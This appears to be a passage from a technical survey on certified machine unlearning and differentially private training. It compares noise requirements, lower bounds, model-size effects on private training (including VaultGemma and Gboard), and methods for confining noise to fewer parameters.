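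Heinzler and colleagues tested this on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, separating 0–4 from 5–9. They first used a random projection to reduce each image to between 15 and 50 numbers. For linear regression, λ_R is λ plus the smallest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which measures how much the data vary in the direction where they vary least. For logistic regression with inputs and weights of length at most 1, λ_R is λ plus about a fifth of that eigenvalue. The table applies the logistic formula to the measured eigenvalues, with a regularizer of λ = 0.0001.

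| Dimensions after projection | Smallest eigenvalue | Noise reduction without an update | Noise reduction for the Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0251 | 50 times | about 130,000 times |
| 20 | 0.0173 | 35 times | about 43,000 times |
| 25 | 0.0126 | 26 times | about 17,000 times |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |

In the tests of the Newton step at ε = 1, noise fitted to the retained data brought accuracy close to that of retraining, even with weak regularization. Noise based on global sensitivity left accuracy close to chance with equally weak regularization. Both kinds of noise are tolerable with strong regularization, but weak regularization often gives the best accuracy before any deletion.

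### When parameters outnumber examples

The advantage can disappear quickly, as the last row of the table shows. Heinzler and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero in the original images, so the gain is "largely hidden" without the projection.

Part of this decline is unavoidable. If every input has length at most 1, the d eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so the smallest can't exceed 1/d. Once d is larger than the number of retained records, n, the smallest eigenvalue is zero, because n records can't vary in more than n directions. Then λ_R equals λ, and the formula gives no reduction.

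Retain sensitivity can itself be large, so a tighter bound would not fully solve the problem. In linear regression with a regularizer and more parameters than records, some direction is perpendicular to every retained input. A single extra record along that direction can change the weights by about 1/(2√(nλ)), whatever the retained data are. Retain sensitivity has to account for such a record even if nobody submitted one. With 10,000 records and λ = 0.0001, the change is about 0.5, which at ε = 1 requires noise with a σ of about 2.4 in every weight.

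Large neural networks often have more parameters than training examples. Their losses are also non-convex, so the smallest curvature can be negative, in which case the formulas for λ_R don't apply. Retain sensitivity is still defined for a network, but the owner would need another way to bound it. Heinzler and colleagues leave efficient estimates for large models to future work.

### Noise fitted to one request

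An owner can avoid the problem of the imaginary record by considering only the records in the actual request. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) defines a certificate for one dataset and one forget set. Both sides of the certificate's comparison use the same calibrated unlearning procedure, so the noise can depend on the deleted record.

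Their simplest version assumes ordinary training by gradient descent on the full dataset, without noise. At each step, record i moves the weights by the learning rate times the length of its own gradient, an amount Δᵢ. The owner keeps one running total per record and updates it at every step:

Nᵢ ← c·Nᵢ + Δᵢ.

The factor c limits how far apart two sets of weights can be after a gradient step, relative to their distance before it. For a smooth convex loss and a suitable learning rate, c is at most 1. At the end of training, Nᵢ is an upper bound on the distance between the trained weights and those from a run without record i.

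To delete the record, the owner takes K noisy gradient steps on the retain set. The standard deviation of the noise in each step is

c^K · Nᵢ / (μ · √(1 + c² + … + c^(2(K−1)))),

where 1/μ is the σ that Balle and Wang's exact condition requires at sensitivity 1, or about 3.73 at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. If c = 1, the accumulated noise is the same as a single Gaussian mechanism would add for a distance of Nᵢ. If c is below 1, the required noise falls exponentially with K. A model that never receives a request needs no noise.

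Benarroch and colleagues tested the method on indoor photographs, using features from a frozen, pretrained vision model. The noise σ needed for the same certificate varied by about a factor of ten between records. A tenfold reduction in σ offsets a hundredfold increase in parameters.

This certificate is weaker than the standard one. It does not cover a series of requests, or a comparison between deleting one record and deleting another. The noise level depends on the deleted record, so publishing it reveals something about how strongly that record influenced training. The theorem also does not extend to deep networks, where c can exceed 1 and Nᵢ could grow exponentially with the length of training, as the noise in Rewind-to-Delete does.

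### Retraining as the statistical limit

The results so far compare particular methods. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, asked how small the excess risk can be under any unlearning algorithm, with no limits on storage or computing time. They proved a lower bound of order

1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)),

and gave an algorithm that achieves it up to the condition number, the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature of the loss. For estimating an average inside a ball, the two bounds match up to constants.

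The 1/n term is the ordinary sampling error. The other term is the extra error from unlearning, which never exceeds (m/n)², however many parameters d the model has. Retraining from scratch already achieves (m/n)², the extra error caused by hostile deletions such as removing the 1s from the coin-flip data. So the minimum extra error from unlearning, unlike that from differential privacy, does not grow without limit as d increases.

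The table gives the error each approach adds to the sampling error for strongly convex losses, assuming a million records, 1,000 deletions and ε = 1. It leaves out constants and the factor for δ. The Newton column uses a sharper analysis by Regehr and colleagues, who reduced the error due to noise to d·m⁴/(ε²n⁴).

| Parameters (d) | Private training, no update | One Newton step | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
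| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.000002 | 0.000001 |
| 1 billion | above 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

At a meaningful ε, approximate unlearning can hardly be more accurate than retraining. According to the formula, halving the unlearning term for a model with 4,000 parameters requires an ε of about 1,400. The benefit of approximate methods must therefore be that they save computing time or storage.

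For strongly convex losses, more computation can also offset the noise that grows with d. Descent-to-Delete, one of the methods that Heinzler and colleagues analyse, takes gradient steps on the retain set and adds noise once at the end. Each step reduces the remaining distance to the optimum by a constant factor, so the noise required shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. At a condition number of 100, a model with a billion parameters needs only about 170 more steps than one with a million to keep the noise vector the same length. A higher condition number requires many more steps. In Heinzler and colleagues' test on 50-dimensional linear regression with a weak regularizer, 1,000 steps did not restore accuracy.

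The algorithm that beats retraining at very large ε shows how little a certificate at that ε requires. The reference run usually returns a random point in a small ball around the retrained weights. Occasionally it returns one from a ball large enough to contain every set of original weights that a permitted deletion could have started from. The unlearning run uses the same large ball but centres the small one on the original weights, so it usually returns weights very close to those the owner was supposed to change.

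If the small ball has radius τ and the algorithm uses the large ball with probability η, the largest ratio between the two probability densities is

1 + (1/η − 1) · ((τ + r)/τ)^d.

The algorithm sets this equal to e^ε. The ratio of volumes grows exponentially with d, so τ and η can both be small only if ε is at least of order d. The method also needs the retrained weights to centre the large ball, so it saves no computing time.

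### Why a positive delta does not help

In differential privacy, allowing a tiny positive δ reduces the dependence on the dimension from d to √d in the worst convex problems. Regehr and colleagues' lower bound holds for any δ up to 1/5, yet their algorithm achieves the same rate with δ = 0, up to the condition number.

In the proof, each hard dataset consists mostly of zeros, plus a few copies of one vector v. There are almost always at most m copies, so a permitted request can delete them all. The retain set then contains only zeros, whatever v was. The certificate therefore forces the output for every v to resemble that of a single reference run on zeros.

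An accurate algorithm must return a different answer for each v, because the average of the original data depends on v. The number of well-separated choices of v grows exponentially with the dimension d. The reference run must return each of the corresponding answers with probability at least about e^(−ε) times (3/4 − δ). These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so e^ε must be at least on the order of the number of choices. The exponent has d + 2 instead of d because the reference run must also be accurate on its own data, which limits how often it can return an answer far from zero.

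An unlearning certificate covers all m deletions at once, so this proof, unlike the packing proof for differential privacy, does not have to change records one at a time. This proof subtracts δ from 3/4 only once for each v, so a small δ barely changes the result.

### What an observer can still learn

Lower noise comes with a narrower guarantee. The certificate requires the final model to resemble a retrained one, but retraining does not protect the records that remain. Heinzler and colleagues point out that even the noise level can depend on the retained data. In the salary example, someone who knew σ could infer how closely the retained salaries cluster around the median.

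The deleted records have some protection from an observer who sees only the final model. If two different forget sets leave the same retain set, both outputs are close to the same reference, so they are also close to each other, with ε doubled and a somewhat larger δ.

That protection can fail if the observer also has the original model. When one record is deleted exactly from an average, ε and δ are both zero, but someone who has the old and new averages can still recover the record. They multiply each average by its number of records and subtract, as with the two sickle cell counts.

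The Newton step creates a similar weakness in linear and logistic regression. After one deletion, the weights change by H⁻¹ times the deleted record's gradient. That gradient is a multiple of the record's feature vector, so an observer who can estimate H can recover the vector up to scale from the change in weights. In the earlier example with a million records and a million parameters, one deletion can move the weights by 0.000001, while the noise vector for a single deletion is about 400 times shorter. If the owner published the original model without noise, the noise that is small enough to preserve accuracy is too small to hide this change. Heinzler and colleagues cite several attacks that use both models to recover information about deleted or retained records.

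*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) describes a further problem that arises when people decide what to delete after seeing a published model. Suppose the model reveals that Ann has an illness, and ten other users delete their records only because of that. If Ann later deletes her own record, the absence of the other ten still carries information about her, which a model retrained from scratch on the remaining data can leak. The paper also warns that methods that store partial computations to speed up later deletions can leak deleted information over a series of releases.

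## Do larger networks do worse when trained with privacy noise?

At the same ε, larger networks have mostly matched or beaten smaller ones in private training, although their noise vectors are longer. Most of this evidence comes from networks pretrained on public data, and the number of weights is rarely the only difference between the models. Networks trained from scratch also gain from extra size, but only up to a point that depends on ε, the amount of data and the computing budget.

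### Why researchers first chose small networks

In the 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD, Abadi and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on handwritten digits at ε = 2. Accuracy did not fall as the number of hidden units grew, and they suggested that larger networks may tolerate noise better. Their standard network, with 1,000 hidden units, reached 95% accuracy at that ε, compared with 98.3% without privacy.

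Later researchers still preferred small models. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) attributes this preference to the fact that the noise vector grows with the number of weights. Some groups designed shallow networks for private training, and others compressed the gradients before adding noise. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the most accurate private model at low ε was a linear model on hand-crafted image features.

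Deep image networks also had a problem unrelated to the length of the noise. Deep networks are hard to train without normalization, and most image networks relied on batch normalization, which rescales the signals from each image using the other images in the batch. DP-SGD rules this out, because clipping limits one example's influence only if the other examples' gradients do not depend on it.

### Two image networks trained from scratch

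De and colleagues trained two standard networks on CIFAR-10 from random weights. The networks' layers have the same widths, but one network has 16 layers and about 2.7 million weights, and the other has 40 layers and about 8.9 million. The table shows their test accuracy at δ = 0.00001, alongside that of the earlier linear model.

| ε | 16 layers | 40 layers | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 56.4% | 60.3% |
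| 2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 3 | 69.2% | 70.7% | 69.3% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 73.5% | – |
| 8 | 79.5% | 81.4% | – |
| No privacy | above 94% | above 95% | 71% |

At the same noise level and batch size, the larger network's noise vector would be about 1.8 times as long. The larger network was still more accurate at ε = 2 and above, and at ε = 1 it was behind by less than the variation between runs. The linear model is the most accurate when the noise is strongest, but it can't learn much more as the noise falls.

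The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of network size, because De and colleagues describe training the 16-layer network with batches of 4,096 images and the 40-layer one with batches of 16,384. Making the batch four times as large can reduce the noise vector to as little as a quarter of its length, which more than offsets the length added by the extra weights.

The training method mattered far more than size. De and colleagues raised the 40-layer network's accuracy on held-out images from 50.8% to 79.7% at ε = 8 by changing only the method. Group normalization, which rescales each image separately, added 15.5 points, larger batches added 3.7, and averaging the gradients of 16 altered copies of each image before clipping added 7.2. A poor result from a large private network may therefore reflect poor settings. Searching for good settings also reduces privacy, and De and colleagues did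 not include that loss in their ε.

### Pretrained language models

Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, fine-tuned all the weights of pretrained language models. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy at ε = 3 rose from 82.5% for RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) to 86.4% for RoBERTa-large (355 million). Larger versions of GPT-2 also did better at turning tables of facts into sentences. The researchers tuned the settings on the smallest model of each family and reused them for the others, so the tuning did not favour large models.

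Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) found in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* that larger models also lost less accuracy when fine-tuned with privacy noise. Their table-to-text results are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human-written sentences.

| Model | Parameters | Parameters that received noise | Private score | Non-private score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, MNLI | 125 million | 1.2 million | 83.5 | 87.6 | 4.1 |
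| RoBERTa-large, MNLI | 355 million | 3.3 million | 87.8 | 90.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2-medium, table to text | 345 million | 0.4 million | 42.0 | 47.1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-2-large, table to text | 774 million | 0.7 million | 43.1 | 47.5 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2-XL, table to text | 1.5 billion | 1.2 million | 43.8 | 48.1 | 4.3 |

The privacy level is ε = 6.7 for MNLI and 6.8 for table-to-text. These results provide little evidence about adding noise to a billion parameters, because Yu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to some of the weight matrices. In GPT-2-XL, fewer than one parameter in a thousand received noise.

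Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning is a more direct test, because the underlying network stays the same while the number of parameters trained with noise changes. Yu and colleagues at first reached only 53.1% on MNLI with full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base, compared with 83.5% with LoRA. But Li, Tramèr and colleagues reached 83.3% with full fine-tuning of the same model at ε = 8, using larger batches and full numerical precision. Yu and colleagues accepted that their settings, not the number of parameters, had caused the poor result.

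Li, Tramèr and colleagues made the same comparison on restaurant descriptions with the smallest GPT-2. At ε = 8, full fine-tuning of 125 million parameters gave a BLEU score of 63.2, and LoRA with 0.15 million gave 63.4. At equal noise levels and batch sizes, the noise vector in full fine-tuning would be about 29 times as long as in LoRA. Prefix-tuning, which trains extra vectors that the model processes before its input, scored only 49.3 with about 10 million parameters. The number of noisy parameters did not predict the score. One possible explanation is the rapid decay of gradients across directions, which Li, Liu and colleagues measured.

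### What public pretraining may hide

Li, Tramèr and colleagues found that the same GPT-2 network scored 63.2 at ε = 8 when it started from pretrained weights, but 24.2 when it started from random weights. Pretraining made a similar difference for image classifiers. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, De and colleagues reached 56.8% accuracy from scratch and 94.7% after pretraining on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. On ImageNet itself at ε = 8, they reached 32.4% from scratch and 86.7% with a different network pretrained on four billion labelled images from an internal Google dataset.

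Larger pretrained models have usually learned more about language or images before private training begins. This better starting point, which lowers the error bound in convex problems, may explain their advantage. Li, Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that their results on model size depend on the pretrained models they chose.

Critics also question what the resulting accuracy and ε mean. *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) is the usual reference for two objections. First, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, although the web text used for pretraining can also contain personal information. Second, if the pretraining data overlap with the private data, the accuracy is inflated and the guarantee no longer protects the shared records.

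Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, avoided this overlap by choosing Wikipedia articles created after the pretraining data of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, had it write articles on the same topics, and measured the share of the claims in its articles that the real articles supported.

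On AI topics, most of which did not exist before 2020, ordinary fine-tuning raised this share from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning raised it to 33.8% at ε = 16 but brought no gain at the stricter ε = 8, where the share was 31.6%. On science topics, whose concepts probably appeared in the pretraining data, private fine-tuning at ε = 8 produced about a third of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. This fits the objection that private fine-tuning works best on material the model has already partly learned in pretraining, but the evidence is weak because each average is uncertain by about four percentage points.

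### The best size for a fixed computing budget

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed public pretraining from the comparison by training BERT models from random weights. The models had 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and were trained to fill in hidden words in sequences of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). The team trained them without noise and at 18 noise levels, for up to 128,000 steps.

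The noise-batch ratio describes the amount of noise in training. If the clipping length is 1, the ratio is σ/B, the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient over a batch of B examples. This amount of noise is the same for a given ratio, whatever the ε, so one training run can represent many combinations of ε, batch size and dataset size. A privacy accounting program can then calculate which combinations would have produced that ratio.

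Larger batches reduce the ratio, but with diminishing returns, because they use each record more often and σ has to rise to keep ε the same. With N people in the dataset and T training steps, the benefit starts to shrink at a batch size roughly proportional to N·√(ε/T).

The cost of training a model with M parameters on sequences of S tokens is about

C = 6 · M · B · S · T

arithmetic operations. At a fixed cost, a model ten times as large therefore leaves only a tenth as much for batch size multiplied by steps. Without privacy, a common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Private training needs larger batches to dilute the noise, so it favours smaller models.

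For example, suppose that 10 million people contribute data and the target is ε = 4. McKenna and colleagues estimate that extra computation stops helping much at about 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations. The best way to spend them is

- a model of 49 million parameters;
- batches of 220,000 sequences;
- 11,000 steps.

The expression N·√(ε/T) gives about 191,000, close to the recommended batch size. The run processes 1.24 trillion tokens, or about 25,000 per parameter. With the same compute, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model of about 1.8 billion parameters, about 36 times as large.

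The best size rises with both the number of people and ε. The table gives it at the point where more computation stops helping.

| People | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.6 million | 19 million | 17 million |
| 10 million | 17 million | 49 million | 70 million |
| 100 million | 130 million | 330 million | 330 million |

McKenna and colleagues find that the best private models are typically at least ten times smaller than non-private ones. At 10²² operations, they estimate that the best size is about 100 million parameters with privacy and 10 billion without. This hundredfold difference may be an overestimate, because they plot the smallest model whose loss is within 1% of the lowest, and a wide range of sizes does about equally well.

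With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train with smaller batches or for fewer steps, so finding that a smaller model does best doesn't show that the noise does more damage in larger ones. In one comparison at 10¹⁹ operations, a model with 335 million parameters could use batches of only 1,295 sequences, while one with 4.5 million could use batches of 283,061. The larger model did very badly at most values of ε.

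A formula that McKenna and colleagues fitted to their results separates these effects. Its term for the limited capacity of small models shrinks as M^(−0.47), while its noise term grows as M^0.07. At the same noise-batch ratio, a model ten times as large has a capacity term about a third as large and a noise term only 17% larger, although its noise vector is 3.2 times as long. The harm from noise therefore grew with model size in these experiments, but far more slowly than √d. Because the noise term grows, the formula implies a best model size for every noise level, even with unlimited computation.

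The exponent of 0.07 is approximate because McKenna and colleagues chose the form of the noise term to fit the data rather than deriving it from theory. They ran every main experiment with batches of 1,024 and varied the noise to imitate larger batches. In follow-up tests, smaller batches sometimes gave a lower loss at the same noise-batch ratio, which they could not explain.

The predicted loss in the example above is also less certain because the example uses each person's data about 240 times, while the experiments covered slightly less than one pass through the dataset. The prediction is more reliable if each person supplies many different sequences and the guarantee protects all of them together. Lower loss also doesn't always mean fewer factual errors. In the GPT-J experiments of Ramesh and colleagues, privately fine-tuned models often predicted the text of real articles better than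 the non-private model did, but made more false claims in articles they wrote themselves.

### A private model with a billion parameters

Google used an updated version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). The model has 1 billion parameters, all trained privately from random weights, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At its release, it was the largest privately trained language model with open weights. Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example of private pretraining in 2026.

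The training run shows how far large batches can offset a high parameter count. With σ = 0.61 and about 518,000 sequences per batch, the noise in each step is about 0.04 times as long as the clipping length, compared with 14 times in the earlier example of a far smaller network with batches of 600. The noise was not necessarily negligible, because the average gradient can be much shorter than the clipping length.

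With these batches, VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens over 100,000 steps, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same amount of compute would be enough to train a non-private model of about 50 billion parameters.

The table compares VaultGemma's scores with two non-private models on school science questions (ARC-Easy), choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) and general knowledge (TriviaQA).

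| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that current private training gives models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's data and older training recipe. Ramesh and colleagues also found VaultGemma less factually accurate than the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which was trained on the same data, but those two models differ in size as well as privacy. Both comparisons include only one private model at one size, so they can't show whether a larger model would lose more from private training.

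VaultGemma's guarantee protects a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. Training could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. Under the general rule for groups, the guarantee for seven copies of one sequence has ε = 14 and δ of about 0.0009. For a person whose writing fills 11 sequences, the rule guarantees no protection, although a more exact calculation might guarantee some. Protecting whole people at ε = 2 would require more noise or more data, so VaultGemma doesn't show that a billion-parameter model is practical at that level of protection.

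### The size of private models in use

Google's Gboard, a keyboard for Android phones, uses privately trained models that are much smaller. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system that trains them inside protected servers on encrypted data from users' devices. The largest model it has trained so far has 10 million parameters. The system's guarantee covers everything one device contributes, which is closer to protecting a person than VaultGemma's guarantee.

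In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a new English model matched the existing one on typing speed and on how often users changed its suggestions. Its privacy budget was about three times smaller. Daly and colleagues measure the budget by ρ, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy, which converts to

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the reduction in ρ from 0.641 to 0.215 lowers ε from about 8.3 to 4.7.

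Much of the improvement came from better scheduling. Over 5,000 rounds of training, the old system used some devices up to eight times, while the new one used each device at most three times and spaced these uses further apart. This reduced the noise level required for the same privacy budget from 9.54 to 5.16. If noise harmed a model in proportion to √d, this reduction would help as much as making the model 3.4 times smaller.

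The small size of these models isn't evidence that noise would ruin larger ones. The earlier system computed gradients on phones, which limited model size. Daly and colleagues say the new system may need graphics processors and faster communication between servers to train much larger models efficiently.

### An experiment that varies size alone

McKenna and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of size, but they studied only one type of model, with up to 778 million parameters, and simulated the batch sizes. A decisive test would train networks of, say, 10 million to 10 billion parameters from random weights. All would use the same records, unit of protection, ε, δ, batch size and number of steps, which would also fix the noise-batch ratio. Researchers would tune the learning rate and clipping length separately for each size, include the privacy loss from tuning in ε, and train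 a non-private copy of every network for comparison.

The gap in loss between the private and non-private copies should roughly triple with every tenfold increase in network size if it depends on parameter count as it does in the worst convex problems. It should stay about the same if it depends on effective dimension and effective dimension does not grow with the network.

Total computation rises with network size in these runs, because each step takes more operations in a larger network. To find out which size a developer should choose, the researchers would therefore also have to train each size with the same total computation, divided in the best way between batch size and number of steps. One private run with 10 billion parameters, at VaultGemma's batch size, sequence length and number of steps, would take about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times as many as VaultGemma took.

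## Can noise be confined to fewer parameters?

Adding noise to all d weights of a network produces a noise vector about σ√d long, and adding it to only k of them shortens the vector to about σ√k. In a network of 11 million weights, limiting the noise to 5,000 makes the vector about 47 times shorter at the same σ. This is easy to arrange in private training, because the developer decides in advance which weights the private data can change, but harder in unlearning, because the deleted data may already have changed every weight.

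| Approach | Effect on the noise | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen public features | d falls to the size of the trainable part | Frozen weights that never depended on the forget set |
| Projection onto k directions | σ√d becomes σ√k | Directions that contain most of the gradient, found without private data |
| Low-rank adapters | d falls to the size of the adapters | Frozen weights that never depended on the forget set |
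| Block-wise noisy fine-tuning with k blocks | Each step's noise is √k times shorter, but the total is unchanged | An estimate of how far apart the trained and retrained models are |
| Noise shaped to the loss | Less noise where it would change predictions most | A linear model and a d × d matrix |

### Frozen public features

Koloskova and colleagues tested the simplest approach with ResNet-18, an image network trained on public data. They froze it, trained a three-layer classifier (the head) on its output features, and applied noisy fine-tuning only to the head. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 85% accuracy in 9 epochs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, it reached 60% in 32 epochs, while retraining took 34. DP-SGD with group privacy, which must hide every possible forget set of that size, stayed below 20% accuracy even at ε = 50.

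Most of this accuracy comes from the public features. Without them, a small network in the same researchers' tests needed 23 epochs of certified unlearning and fine-tuning to reach 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The saving over retraining on CIFAR-100 is only about 6%. Retraining a head also takes little compute, because the owner can compute each image's features once and store them.

The certificate for the head covers the whole model only if the frozen part never depended on the forget set. The model is a pair (φ, w), with frozen weights φ and head w. If φ is the same with and without the forget set, attaching it to the head is post-processing, so ε and δ stay the same.

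Now suppose that the forget set helped to train φ, and that retraining would have given different frozen weights. Let S be the set of all models whose frozen part is exactly φ. The unlearned model is in S with probability 1, and the reference model with probability 0. The definition of unlearning then requires

1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ,

so δ must be 1, and there is no guarantee at any ε. More noise in the head does not help.

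The owner therefore cannot certify the deletion of any of a frozen network's pretraining data. If a photograph is in both the public collection and the private dataset, unlearning it from the head leaves its influence on φ in place. The same problem arises if the owner tries several public networks and keeps the one that works best on the private data, because the choice of φ then depends on records that people may later delete.

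If the head is a single linear layer, freezing the rest of the network also makes the model a generalized linear model on fixed features, so the theorems for convex losses apply. Benarroch and colleagues relied on this when they tailored noise to individual records using features from DINOv2, a frozen vision model. Their proof would generally not cover a three-layer head.

The certificate also extends to groups of records and to training on small batches in a fixed, repeating order. If the owner knows the group during training, one extra running total is enough to set the noise. Otherwise the owner can add up the totals of the individual records, which is valid but often adds more noise than necessary. If ten records pull the weights equally hard in unrelated directions, their combined effect is about 3.2 times that of one record, but their totals add up to ten times one record's total.

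### Projection and low-rank adapters

Private training can also confine the noise to a few directions that do not correspond to individual weights. Let V be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. Instead of adding noise to all d coordinates of a clipped gradient g, the program computes

V(Vᵀg + ξ),

where ξ is Gaussian noise with only k coordinates. Projection never lengthens a gradient, so the sensitivity bound still holds, and the noise is √(d/k) times shorter. The cost is that the program loses any part of g outside the k directions.

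The developer can find the directions from gradients on public data without weakening the privacy guarantee. In the sentiment experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues, 100 directions were enough to train about 7 million parameters, so confining the noise to those directions would make the noise vector about 265 times shorter. But they found the directions from the private gradients before adding noise. Public text could replace those gradients only if its own gradients lay in nearly the same directions. The accuracy gain would also be small, because adding noise to every trained parameter had lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

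Random directions need no public data, but they don't provide this gain. Suppose each step uses a new random subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions. Projected gradients are about ten times shorter, so the clipping length and σ can each be ten times smaller. Because the noise also has fewer dimensions, the noise vector is 100 times shorter. But the average progress in any given direction is 100 times smaller too. Raising the learning rate 100-fold restores the progress, but it also returns the noise to its original size.

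Random compression helps in linear models, where Arora and colleagues used it to shorten the feature vectors before training. It works because a linear model's predictions depend only on inner products between weights and features, and random compression approximately preserves those inner products. A deep network, however, has no fixed feature vectors to compress.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) freeze a weight matrix W and train a correction to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, a correction of rank 8 has 16,384 parameters instead of about a million, so the norm of the noise vector is eight times smaller. Li, Tramèr and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in private training of GPT-2 and found almost no difference in accuracy.

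Whether an unlearning certificate for the adapter covers the whole model depends on which data trained W. It does if only the adapter was trained on records that people can delete, because the adapter then plays the same role as the head on a frozen image network. The owner could also achieve exact unlearning by retraining the adapter without the deleted records.

If the forget set helped to train W, adding a new adapter can't certify its removal, because anyone who detaches the adapter gets the original model back. Permanently adding the adapter's correction, BA, to W does not solve this either. In a layer with 1,024 inputs and a rank-8 adapter, the correction is zero on a 1,016-dimensional space of inputs, so the layer's outputs for those inputs are unchanged.

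Adapters can still change what a model outputs. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) applies them to models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters. The method raises the model's error on the forget set, lowers it on the retain set, and uses bounded functions in the adapters to keep weights and gradients stable. It scores well on tests of forgetting and usefulness, but those tests do not amount to a certificate.

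Dolgova and Stich make the same objection to permanently freezing part of a network. Information about the forget set may be spread across all the weights, so the owner would have to prove that the frozen part contains none of it. For ViT-Tiny, they estimated a distance of 0.25 between models trained with and without the deleted data. Splitting the weights into two random halves leaves a distance of about 0.18 in each, and adding noise to one half does not hide the difference in the other.

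### Adding noise one block at a time

The alternative that Dolgova and Stich propose, block-wise noisy fine-tuning, eventually adds noise to every weight but never to all of them at once:

1. Divide the space of weights into k blocks at right angles to one another.
2. Freeze everything except one block, and take T clipped, noisy gradient steps on the retain set within that block.
3. Repeat for each of the other blocks.
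4. Fine-tune the whole network on the retain set without noise.

A block can be a set of random directions within each layer, a random selection of weights, or a group of whole layers. Random directions require storing a matrix whose size grows with the square of the layer's dimension, while the other two choices need little or no extra memory.

The proof keeps track of a separate gap between the unlearned and reference models in each block. Noise in block i closes only the gap in that block, and adds εᵢ to the total Rényi divergence of order q. The full guarantee is

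ε = ε₁ + … + ε_k + ln(1/δ)/(q − 1).

If the weights are split into k equal blocks, each block gets 1/k of the Rényi budget so that the total stays the same. This multiplies the required σ² by k. But each block contains about 1/√k of the distance between the models and 1/√k of the gradient's length. The noise formula contains the product of the limits on these two quantities, C₀ and C₁, so dividing each limit by √k divides σ² by k. The two changes cancel, and every weight receives noise of the same variance as before.

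A single step now adds noise of length σ√(d/k) instead of σ√d. Once all k blocks have received noise, the accumulated noise has the same length as in the standard method. The calculation also assumes that the distance between the models is split almost equally among the blocks. This is likely for blocks made of random directions, but layers may differ greatly. If one of four layer-wise blocks contained the whole distance, its limit C₀ would have to be twice as large as under an equal split.

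The block-wise method is much more accurate than standard noisy fine-tuning. In the MNIST test, it reached 88.1% accuracy at ε = 75 and 88.5% at ε = 90, compared with 14% and 35% for the standard method. Both block-wise results are close to the 89.3% reached by retraining.

Dolgova and Stich deleted each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn from a ResNet-18. Test accuracy averaged 83.8% after unlearning and 85.3% after retraining, and unlearning took 0.8 minutes instead of 44. The images of the deleted class also passed a membership inference test, in which an attack program tries to recognise training examples. But the total ε was 165,000, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor with more than 70,000 digits, so the evidence that the network forgot anything comes from the attack test rather than the certificate.

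The guarantee was also weak for ViT-Tiny, but the results are more informative because the researchers varied the number of blocks. The table shows results for deleting a random tenth of CIFAR-10 at ε = 50. The noise lengths follow from the paper's formula and listed settings. The lowest accuracy is the accuracy before ordinary fine-tuning.

| Blocks (k) | Noise length per step | Lowest accuracy | Final accuracy | Time for the noisy steps |
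|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89 | 37.6% | 89.7% | 1.5 seconds |
| 4 | 63 | 41.7% | 89.9% | 2.3 seconds |
| 8 | 44 | 40.1% | 89.7% | 4.0 seconds |
| 16 | 31 | 34.3% | 89.6% | 9.0 seconds |
| 32 | 22 | 34.4% | 89.6% | 24.7 seconds |

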